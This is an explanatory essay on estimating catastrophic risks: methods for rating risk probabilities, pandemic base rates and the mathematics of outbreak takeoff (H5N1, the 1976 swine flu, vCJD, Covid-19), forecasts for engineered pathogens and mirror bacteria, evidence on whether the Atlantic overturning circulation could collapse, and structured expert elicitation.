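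### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the probability of catastrophes from 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45 percent of their sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. This included every source on AI. They rated ten methods by how well each uses evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and how useful the results are. Here are five of them:

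| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

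The researchers rated the methods informally, and no method scored well on everything. They particularly wanted more use of structured expert elicitation, in which specialists give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. They also complained that researchers kept repeating poorly supported figures when better ones were available.

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had proposed showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for a final judgment. Beard and colleagues disagreed because they feared this would blend quite different perspectives and lose what was distinctive in each. That loss matters because agreement between methods is strong evidence only if the methods are independent. Publishing each method's result before the panel meets can prevent it.

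Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should start from the decisions people face.

Baum also separated the chance of an event from the chance that it would be severe enough to end civilisation. In an invented example, if the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year and a war had a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, the combined risk would be 0.1 percent a year. This separation helps combine theory with base rates because the two parts need different evidence. A record of crises and wars can help estimate how often a nuclear war might start, but estimating whether civilisation would survive one requires models of climate, farming and recovery.

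Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve on both. Their original survey had already identified some simple improvements. Few people who published their own estimates had practised on questions with known answers, although a few hours of training can make most people reasonably calibrated. Many also left out their reasoning or their uncertainty, which would have taken little effort to include.

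## New pathogens: many outbreaks, few pandemics

Epidemics happen every year, so anyone forecasting the next pandemic has plenty of cases to start from. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemics worldwide between 1990 and 2019, or about 40 a year. Hardly any became pandemics. But a forecast for a particular virus may have an empty reference class, as with H5N1 bird flu, which has never caused a pandemic. Epidemiologists also have a good theory of how infections pass from person to person, which works well once a virus is spreading among people but much less well for predicting whether an animal virus will ever start to.

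### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues estimated how often to expect a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. They collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600, roughly one a year. That is far fewer than 40 a year, partly because they counted overlapping outbreaks of the same disease as one epidemic, wherever the outbreaks occurred.

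They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 flu killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year, and Covid-19 killed 0.33 per 1,000 per year in its first 72 weeks. To estimate how common each intensity is, they fitted a curve to the 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines or drugs had ended many of them, and they left out HIV and Covid-19 because those epidemics weren't over. Death tolls survive for 182 of the 395, and another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each.

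For large epidemics the curve is a power law, like Clauset and Woodard's for terrorist attacks. But a tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times rarer, compared with 25 times for an attack, so extreme cases are a larger share of epidemics than of attacks. On the fitted curve, about 1 epidemic in 40 is at least as intense as Covid-19.

The chance of such an epidemic in a given year is roughly this share multiplied by the number of new epidemics a year. That number has varied ninefold since 1600, so Marani and colleagues used the count for 2000 to 2019 to estimate the present risk:

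| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 as it happened | 59 years | 1.7% |
| Covid-19 if it had spread unchecked | 209 years | 0.5% |
| The 1918 flu | 400 years | 0.25% |

The middle row gives the estimate if Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and quarantines, the highest ratio that one modelling study found for some countries. Few of the historical epidemics faced comparable restrictions, so this row seems the better estimate of how often a virus as dangerous as the Covid-19 virus will appear. The 1.7 percent is the chance of an epidemic that kills at the rate Covid-19 did under restrictions, even though people do little to stop it.

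People have confused the two figures. Marani and colleagues calculated a 38 percent chance of seeing the rarer, 209-year event in a 100-year lifetime. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* instead gives 38 percent as the chance that someone born in 2000 has already seen the more frequent, 59-year event. The chance of seeing that event over 100 years is about 82 percent.

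A plague epidemic in the 1660s is doubtful evidence about a virus that emerges in the 2030s, because medicine, sanitation and travel have changed so much. Marani and colleagues reply, in effect, that one curve fits very different diseases over almost four orders of magnitude of intensity. But a good fit to the pooled record doesn't show that the curve had the same shape in every century. Early chroniclers probably missed many small epidemics, which would make large ones look too common. Marani and colleagues accept that reporting has changed but think their recent counts are unaffected. If so, the estimated number of epidemics isn't biased by the change, but the estimated sizes still come from the old records.

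They give a 95 percent interval of 55 to 64 years for the Covid-scale event, which is implausibly narrow. They calculated their intervals by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50 percent and refitting the curve. This accounts for errors in old death counts but not for the possibility that past epidemics are a poor guide to future ones. They also expect the risk to change. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider consistent with recent trends, an epidemic like the 1918 flu would occur every 127 years instead of every 400.

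In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to pandemics that kill most of humanity and estimated that these occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. The 1918 flu, the most intense epidemic in their data, killed about 2 percent of the world's population by their preferred estimate. We can't tell from the record whether the curve holds for an epidemic dozens of times deadlier.

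### Why most introductions die out

The theory starts from R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, each chain of infections eventually dies out. If it is above 1, the infection can keep growing, but it can also easily die out by chance while only a few people have it. For example, the first person may recover without infecting anyone.

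Let q be the chance that the chain of infections started by one person dies out. If that person infects n others, all n of their chains must die out too, which has probability qⁿ if the chains are independent. So q equals the average of qⁿ over the possible values of n, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose R0 is 1.5 and everyone is equally infectious. The number of people each case infects then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, and the equation becomes q = e^(−1.5(1−q)). This gives a q of about 0.42, so the infection has a 58 percent chance of taking off. If people vary more in how many others they infect, so that the number follows a geometric distribution, q is 1/R0. The chance of takeoff then falls to 33 percent, although the average person still infects 1.5 others.

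Many diseases vary more than that. In 2005 James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed a framework, which *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes* describes, in which each person has their own expected number of infections. The variation depends on a number k, and a smaller k means that fewer people cause most of the spread. The equation is then q = (1 + R0(1−q)/k)^(−k), and the geometric case is k = 1. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives values of k for three coronaviruses. The table applies them to an imaginary virus with an R0 of 1.5:

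| Variation between people | First case infects nobody | Chance of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 22% | 58% |
| k = 1 (geometric) | 40% | 33% |
| k = 0.26, as for MERS | 61% | 15% |
| k = 0.16, as for SARS | 69% | 10% |
| k = 0.1, as for Covid-19 | 76% | 7% |

Superspreading gives little protection once a virus arrives repeatedly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, from early in the pandemic, estimated the dispersion parameter k at about 0.1 for an R0 of 2.5, with about 10 percent of cases causing 80 percent of the spread. On those figures, one infected traveller had a 14 percent chance of starting a lasting epidemic, but ten had a 78 percent chance. A few outbreaks that die out are therefore weak evidence that a virus is harmless. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that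 superspreading can cause a large outbreak even when R0 is below 1, so a single large outbreak does not show that a virus can sustain an epidemic.

### H5N1 bird flu

H5N1 mainly infects birds, and people usually catch it from poultry or, more recently, from dairy cattle. Avian Flu Diary's *WHO* (2026), a blog post that reproduces official World Health Organization figures, reports 1,005 human infections and 479 deaths from 2003 to 7 October 2026. None of these infections started a pandemic, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,005, or 0.3 percent, on the chance that any one infection does.

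At an average of 42 infections a year, this allows a pandemic risk of up to 13 percent a year. Dividing 3 by the 24 years of the record gives the same answer, so counting infections instead of years changes the estimate only if the number of infections per year changes. Missed cases also have little effect on the annual bound. Our World in Data's *Track confirmed human cases of H5N1 “bird flu” since 1997* points out that laboratories test only a small fraction of potential cases. If the true number were ten times higher, the bound per infection would be ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many infections each year, so the annual bound would stay the same.

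According to the theory of takeoff, a virus that can spread between people often dies out, so the absence of a pandemic is weak evidence that the virus can't yet spread this way. Suppose that some of the 1,005 infections were with viruses that had an R0 of 1.5 between people, and that each of these infections had a 33 percent chance of taking off. The absence of a pandemic would only limit them to about 9 of the 1,005, or 0.9 percent. With superspreading like that of SARS, the limit would be about 30. Tracing the contacts of infected people provides much better evidence, because it can detect chains of infection that die out.

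A worse problem with the bound is that the virus evolves. H5N1 rarely passes between people, so its R0 in humans is now well below 1 and no introduction of the present virus should cause a pandemic. The risk depends on whether that will change. When R0 is below 1, a chain contains 1/(1−R0) people on average, which is 1.1 people at an R0 of 0.1 and ten at 0.9. Each extra infection gives the virus another opportunity to adapt, so a partly adapted virus is more dangerous even while every chain is dying out. We can infer little from a thousand infections with a poorly adapted virus about what the next thousand would do if the virus were better adapted.

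The infections are also not independent. A useful mutation could arise in cattle and then be present in every worker who catches the virus from that herd. The mix of infections has changed too. Indonesia has had 200 cases but none since 2019, according to WHO's *Avian Influenza Weekly Update Number 1059* (2026). The United States has reported 76 cases of H5 bird flu since April 2024, 46 of them in people exposed to dairy cattle, according to the European figures in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Exposure to the virus is also growing. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) counts 7,860 outbreaks in wild birds in the season that ended in September 2026, up from 1,927 the season before.

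Experts disagree about how much this matters. The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *How to Cause a Bird Flu Pandemic*, says that the risk of a pandemic has never been higher, but that nobody can predict whether the virus will cause one. WHO judged in August 2026 that the overall pandemic risk had not changed significantly from previous years. More infections in more species should raise the risk, as Rasmussen argues, but nobody can yet measure by how much.

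In October and November 2026, American authorities reported five more human cases, at least four of them in dairy workers. One patient in Washington State died. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. Investigators found no spread to contacts, and WHO rated the risk to the general public as low.

Forecasters have mostly started from base rates. *Bird Flu* reports that a panel gave a 4.5 percent chance of at least 10,000 confirmed cases of human-to-human spread in 2025. One member started from 0.7 to 1 percent a year for an H5N1 pandemic and moved up because the virus was infecting more mammals. Another started from 4 percent for any flu pandemic and moved down to 3.5 percent because no bird flu had ever kept spreading between people. The two reached similar answers from different reference classes,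 so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Other forecasts are about whether the WHO will declare an international emergency, which requires far less than a pandemic. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 7 percent chance that it would declare one for H5N1 before 2026, and it did not. In late 2025, forecasters on another site, Metaculus, gave a 40 percent chance of an emergency over any avian flu in humans before 2030, or about 12 percent a year (*Will the WHO declare an avian influenza virus in humans*, 2024). That forecast was earlier 66 percent, according to Metaculus' *Will there be any reported human-to-human transmission of highly pathogenic avian influenza* (2024).

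There have been four flu pandemics since 1918, a rate of about 4 percent a year. H5N1 is only one of the viruses that could cause the next, so a yearly risk of 1 to 4 percent seems reasonable for an H5N1 pandemic. Growing exposure to the virus is a reason to prefer the upper half of that range.

The death toll is even less certain. Worldwide, 48 percent of people with confirmed infections died, but in the United States since 2024 the figure is about 4 percent. Doctors in earlier outbreaks tested mainly people who were very ill, and the virus also differs. One member of the panel thought the death rate in a pandemic could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent.

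### Swine flu, mad cow disease and Covid-19

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled a pig virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. Some experts believed that flu pandemics came about every eleven years and that old types returned once most people had lost their immunity. A virus like the one from 1918 fitted both ideas. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a memo that the virus was projected to kill one million Americans that year, which is about how many would die at the 1918 death rate in a population twice the size of 1918's.

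That figure assumed the pandemic was certain. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the decision for the government, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2 to 20 percent. The government vaccinated about 45 million people in the last three months of 1976. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in total.

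In 2007 Justin Lessler and colleagues estimated the virus's R0 at Fort Dix at about 1.2. It was probably lower outside the crowded barracks, perhaps below 1. Nobody knew this in March 1976, and even a 2 percent chance of a million deaths would mean 20,000 expected deaths, so preparing a vaccine was sensible. Starting injections when no second outbreak had appeared was harder to justify. One government adviser had raised the option of stockpiling the vaccine and waiting.

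Forecasts were much wider for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease that people catch by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". British doctors identified it in 1996, after millions of people had eaten infected beef. Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated in 1997 that the eventual number of cases could be anywhere from 75 to 80,000. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues gave a range of 63 to 136,000. The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

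The main unknown was the incubation period, the time between infection and illness. Suppose 50 people have died in the first ten years. If a quarter of eventual deaths occur that early, the total will be 200. If only one in a thousand does, it will be 50,000. The early deaths fit both totals, and no improvement in the model could determine which is correct.

More years of data could. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and then fell, which ruled out most of the scenarios with a large epidemic still to come. In 2003 Ghani and colleagues expected 40 more deaths, with a 95 percent range of 9 to 540, and the actual number was just under 60. The earlier ranges had also contained the right answer. They look alarmist mainly to people who remember only the upper end. (The disease may not be entirely over. A later survey of stored appendixes suggested that about 1 in 2,000 Britons carried the abnormal protein,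 although the meaning of that result is disputed.)

Early estimates for Covid-19 were far more precise. By March 2020 the consensus range for R0 was 2 to 3. That month, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9 percent among infected people. Their model predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if people didn't change their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the prediction can't be scored directly. But the assumed death rate was near the estimate from antibody surveys in England after the first wave, which was close to 1 percent.

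A forecaster who distrusted such models could be much further off. Also in March 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis pointed out that the data were very poor and calculated that if 1 percent of Americans caught the virus and 0.3 percent of those died, about 10,000 people would die. More than a million Americans eventually died. Ioannidis offered the figure as an illustration rather than a forecast, but the theory did not support the 1 percent. It implied that a virus with an R0 above 2 would infect most of the population unless something stopped it.

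Covid-19 was easier to forecast largely because people usually fell ill within a week of infection, so a few weeks of data were enough to estimate how quickly it spread. Forecasters had to wait years for the same information about vCJD. In 1976 they never got it, because the chain of infections had already ended.

### Engineered pathogens

Even a laboratory accident can have a useful reference class if the pathogen is familiar. In October 2026 a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of what appeared to be plague. Alexander (2026) reports in *Top Forecasters On The Plague* that the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 0.7 percent chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the following twelve months, with a range of 0.1 to 2 percent. The forecasters reasoned that antibiotics usually contain plague and that no further cases were known. They also allowed for a drug-resistant strain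 or a different disease.

No such record exists for a pathogen that someone has designed to be worse than natural ones. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports estimates from superforecasters, people selected for their accurate records on short-range questions, who took part in a 2022 tournament. These are their median probabilities by 2100:

| Cause | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Human extinction |
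|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were slightly less likely than natural ones to cause a catastrophe but about five times as likely to cause extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2120 at about 3.3 percent, over 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Ord's estimate covers a longer period and includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a factor of 300. For natural pathogens, where Ord and the superforecasters could both use history, their estimates differed by a factor of less than six.

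The superforecasters answered these questions in a single survey after the tournament, without the months of debate they devoted to other risks. The organisers had left the questions out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. That concern is reasonable, but as a result these forecasts received less scrutiny than most.

In 2025 FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4 percent. Most of the experts expected AI to match the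 virologists on this test after 2030, but FRI and the testing organisation SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

The 0.3 percent starting point may be too low. A flu virus that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one estimate it killed about 700,000 people. One such event in about 80 years is a rate of 1.2 percent a year, four times the experts' figure, though a single disputed case isn't enough to show that their figure is too low. The fivefold increase for AI is pure judgment. It depends on whether a lack of expertise now prevents most attacks, which a test of knowledge can't show.

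Mirror bacteria have no precedent. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread with few natural predators. They thought making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

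The warning contained no probability. For a catastrophe to happen, someone would have to make the organism, it would have to escape and find enough to eat, and immune systems would have to fail against it. Researchers can study some of these steps separately with harmless mirror molecules, but they can't test the whole sequence without creating the danger. There is also no natural evidence of safety comparable to the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. Since no mirror bacterium exists yet and few other lines of research need one, a government could accept the scientists' recommendation even if it thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

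## Climate tipping points: models, old climates and expert judgment

Epidemiologists can study modern outbreaks to forecast pandemics, but nobody has observed a large part of the climate system pass a tipping point. Climate scientists instead rely on physics, traces of shifts from many thousands of years ago, and one another's judgment. One of their longest-running disputes is about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents.

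The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic. Around Greenland and Norway the water cools, becomes denser and sinks, then flows back south at depth. At the latitude of Florida, the Atlantic carries about a quarter of the heat that the oceans and atmosphere move toward the North Pole, mostly through the AMOC, according to *Overturning in the subpolar North Atlantic*.

### A current with two stable states

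In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a very simple model to show that such a circulation could have two stable states, one on and one off. In a stripped-down version of his model, cold drives the flow and fresh water opposes it, because fresh water is lighter than salt water and sinks less readily. Let S be how much fresher the north is than the south, and let q be the strength of the flow, on a scale where q = 1 − S. Rain, rivers and melting ice add fresh water to the north at a rate F, and the flow carries it away at a rate q × S. The current is steady when these rates are equal:

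F = q × (1 − q).

The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when q is 0.5. If F rises above 0.25, fresh water builds up in the north and slows the flow. The slower flow removes less fresh water (equivalently, brings in less salt), so the north becomes fresher still. Oceanographers call this loop the salt feedback. In the model, the feedback continues until the current runs weakly in the opposite direction.

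The tipping point is therefore at F = 0.25. At 0.24 the current still has 60 percent of its full strength, but a small further increase in F shuts it down. Lowering F back to 0.24 doesn't restart the current, because the reversed flow is stable too. The current would restart only if F fell to zero.

Stommel's model leaves out winds, sea ice and nearly everything else about the ocean. *Atlantic overturning*, a review of observations, says it is unclear whether the real circulation can flip as it does in the model.

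### Collapses in ice-age climates

Ice cores from Greenland record about 25 abrupt warmings during the last ice age, known as Dansgaard-Oeschger events. Many researchers attribute them to the AMOC switching between states. The ice age lasted roughly 100,000 years, so the base rate was about one event per 4,000 years, or 2.5 percent a century. No shift of that size has happened in the 11,700 years since, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.6 percent a century for a warm climate like that of recent millennia.

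Neither figure is a good guide to this century. As *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* (2010) points out, the ancient shifts began from different conditions, and humans are changing the climate faster and in a different pattern. Ice sheets then covered Canada and Scandinavia and could release vast numbers of icebergs into the Atlantic. Today a shift would probably start with warmer air. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) cites analyses in which changes in heat over the regions where surface water sinks are at least ten times as important as changes in fresh water, even when Greenland's meltwater is included.

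In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* broad agreement that the evidence for total collapses near the end of the ice age is weaker than researchers once thought. The participants still considered it almost certain that the circulation changed in those periods. Forecasters can therefore use the ice ages as evidence that the AMOC can change a great deal, but not to count how often it collapses.

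### Slow recovery as a warning

Some researchers have looked for signs of an approaching tipping point in the AMOC's recent behaviour. In the simple model, if a wet year adds a little extra fresh water to the north, the flow weakens and then recovers at a speed proportional to 2q − 1. The table shows what happens as F increases, with the variance (the size of the random swings) set to 1 when F is zero.

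| Fresh water (F) | Steady flow (q) | Speed of recovery | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | no limit |

Recovery slows because the feedback cancels more and more of the force that restores the flow. The current hasn't recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives, so its swings grow. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. Researchers use both changes as early-warning signals.

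Forecasters can also use these signals to estimate when the system will tip. In this model the square of the recovery speed equals 1 − 4F, so it falls in a straight line if fresh water increases steadily. Suppose a forecaster measures a recovery speed of 10 percent a month in 1925 and 8 percent in 1975 (invented numbers). The squares are 100 and 64, and the line through them reaches zero, the tipping point, in 2064. But the date would be 2039 if the 1975 speed was really 7.5 percent, and 2105 if it was 8.5 percent.

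Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used a more sophisticated version of this method. They used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute for direct measurements of the AMOC, which have been continuous only since 2004. They subtracted twice the average global warming to isolate the effect of the current. Variance and autocorrelation had both been above their earlier range since about 1970. They then fitted a model in which the AMOC started moving toward a tipping point in 1924, and extended the model into the future.

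In August 2025, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2025) corrected their estimated date of collapse to 2065, with a 95 percent interval of 2037 to 2109. Their *Author Correction* reported a coding error that had moved the date by eight years. The figures in 2023 news reports, which gave a collapse between 2025 and 2095, most likely around 2057, are therefore out of date. The year 2057 is now only the result of a simpler method that they used as a check. An earlier draft of the paper had given an interval of 2034 to 2128.

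An eight-year error matters little when the interval is 72 years wide, but the assumptions matter more. If the Ditlevsens subtract the average global warming once instead of twice, the estimate moves to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. They subtracted it twice because this best matched other estimates of the current between 1957 and 2004. They acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger if their model is wrong.

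### Objections to the date

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that can't tip. The method gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that a tipping point is coming and estimates only when. A date from it is therefore no evidence that the AMOC will tip.

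Ben-Yami and colleagues then applied the method to other data on the real ocean. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and research groups fill the gaps in different ways. Of the data sets they compared, only the one the Ditlevsens had used had variance that rose over the whole period, and Ben-Yami and colleagues attribute at least part of that rise to the gap filling. With another data set, the estimated date of collapse was after the year 3000. When they used a different pattern of sea temperatures to represent the AMOC, some dates were later than 4700 and some versions gave no collapse. They put the full range at 2050 to infinity.

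The extrapolation also assumes that the pressure on the AMOC will keep growing as it has in the past. For carbon dioxide, this would require rapidly growing use of fossil fuels and no climate policy.

These objections seem decisive against the date but weaker against the claim that the AMOC has lost stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues still find a significant slowing of recovery when they allow for errors in the data. But recovery can slow for other reasons, and participants at the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that early-warning statistics are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because of false alarms.

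Tests on past events can make the method look better than it is. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an excellent "prediction", from sediment cores, of the cooling that ended a greenhouse climate 34 million years ago. But researchers already knew that this record ended in a transition. To find out how often the signals give false alarms, they would also need records without a transition.

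Computer simulations suggest that the method could need centuries of data. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that the signals appeared up to 250 years before a collapse in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Direct measurements of the real AMOC cover 22 years. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that even detecting a decline with 90 percent confidence would take 29 to 67 years of such measurements.

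### Why climate models seem to disagree

Climate models calculate how the air, ocean and ice respond to a change, so they don't depend on past collapses or early-warning signals. But three recent studies seem to reach opposite conclusions. Their results are in sverdrups, or millions of cubic metres of water per second. The AMOC now carries about 17 sverdrups.

*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) describes a 2,200-year simulation in which greenhouse gases stayed at their preindustrial level and fresh water was added very slowly to the North Atlantic. After about 1,750 years the AMOC collapsed, falling from 10 sverdrups to 2 within a century. The flow of added fresh water rose by only 0.03 sverdrups during that century, so the salt feedback caused most of the collapse. Several European cities cooled by 5 to 15°C.

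The simulation by van Westen and colleagues shows that a tipping point can exist in a complex climate model, which many researchers had doubted, but not that one is near. It required about 80 times as much fresh water as Greenland's ice now supplies, although van Westen and colleagues think that errors in the model's rainfall make its AMOC too stable. They propose using the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic as a physics-based warning signal. In the simulation, this amount reached a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. Estimates for the real ocean show it moving toward a minimum, but the records are too short to give a date.

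The same simulation provided a test of the Ditlevsens' method, because the date of the collapse was known. The method worked when both variance and autocorrelation were rising, but it gave inaccurate dates for most 150-year stretches of data.

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, examined 34 models in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. After 90 years the AMOC had weakened by 20 to 81 percent, but it hadn't stopped in any of them. It also didn't stop in the seven models that had runs with a large, sudden input of fresh water. Winds around Antarctica kept pulling deep water to the surface, and an equal amount had to sink in the Atlantic, Pacific or Indian Ocean. A new sinking current formed in the Pacific or Indian Ocean in almost all the models, but it was too weak to replace the AMOC completely. Baker and colleagues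 concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely.

Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues, also in 2025, studied simulations that continued beyond 2100. Warmer air keeps surface water from cooling enough in winter to sink. The surface layer in the sinking regions is normally about 1,000 metres deep in March, when mixing is deepest. In these simulations it shrank to less than 200 metres over 20 to 30 years. The supply of dense water then ran out, and the deep southward current faded over the next 50 to 100 years. According to Drijfhout's *Corrigendum* (2025), the northern part of the AMOC shut down by 2300 in 70 percent of runs with very high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions.

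| Study | What changed in the models | Period | What counted as collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Westen and colleagues | Fresh water, added very slowly | 2,200 years | An abrupt fall to almost no flow |
| Baker and colleagues | Carbon dioxide or fresh water, added suddenly | 90 years | No flow, or less than 6 sverdrups |
| Drijfhout and colleagues | Greenhouse gases, under emissions scenarios | To 2300 | Loss of the deep northern overturning |

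Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different time spans and definitions of collapse. A circulation that is still flowing after 90 years may shut down after 200. Baker and colleagues first describe a collapse as weakening to zero or reversing, but their forecast uses a threshold of 6 sverdrups, as Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) clarified in *Author Correction*. In some of their models, the Antarctic winds sustained only about 2 sverdrups of the AMOC, which is as weak as the current in van Westen and colleagues' simulation a century after its collapse began. Drijfhout and colleagues would count an AMOC as shut down even if a shallow current remained, because that current would carry no heat to the far north. This is probably the most relevant definition for someone in Norway.

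Researchers still disagree about whether the models are biased. They long suspected that their models made the AMOC too stable. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks now ask whether the latest models make it too unstable, since some of these models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases and direct measurements show no clear decline in the current. They recommend checking for this bias but don't conclude that it exists.

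The 37 percent of runs isn't a 37 percent chance either, because modelling groups share code and contribute unequal numbers of runs. Running one model many times avoids that problem but creates others. Under intermediate emissions, the AMOC collapsed in two of ten runs of a NASA model that differed only in their starting conditions. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) notes that one could take this as a 20 percent chance. With only ten runs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent, and that range doesn't account for how well the model represents the ocean.

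### Asking the experts

When models disagree, someone has to judge how much to trust each one. In 2007 Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published interviews with 12 climate scientists about the AMOC. Assuming 4°C of warming by 2100, eight put the chance of triggering a collapse clearly above zero, and three put it above 40 percent.

In a larger study published in 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five events: a major change in the AMOC, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift in El Niño. Each scientist could give a range of probabilities for an event under different amounts of warming. The researchers used these ranges to derive a conservative lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. It was 16 percent for warming of 2 to 4°C above 2000 levels, and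 56 percent for more than 4°C.

These figures are easy to misread as forecasts for the AMOC. With five events at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one is 23 percent if they are independent and 5 percent if they always happen together. Kriegler and colleagues therefore also asked how each event would change the chances of the others. Later calculations can use estimates like these in ways that make their origin less obvious. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, for example, takes some of the links between tipping points in its economic model from an expert survey.

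The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Before the real questions, the experts answer test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, an ideal expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

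Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an ideal expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose the true answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across these four bins for one expert, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 for another. The first expert scores about 0.6 and the second about 0.00014, because half of the true answers lay outside the second expert's ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a score that rewards narrow ranges. The score for narrow ranges varies far less between experts, so it can't make up for the second expert's poor calibration. Organisers usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

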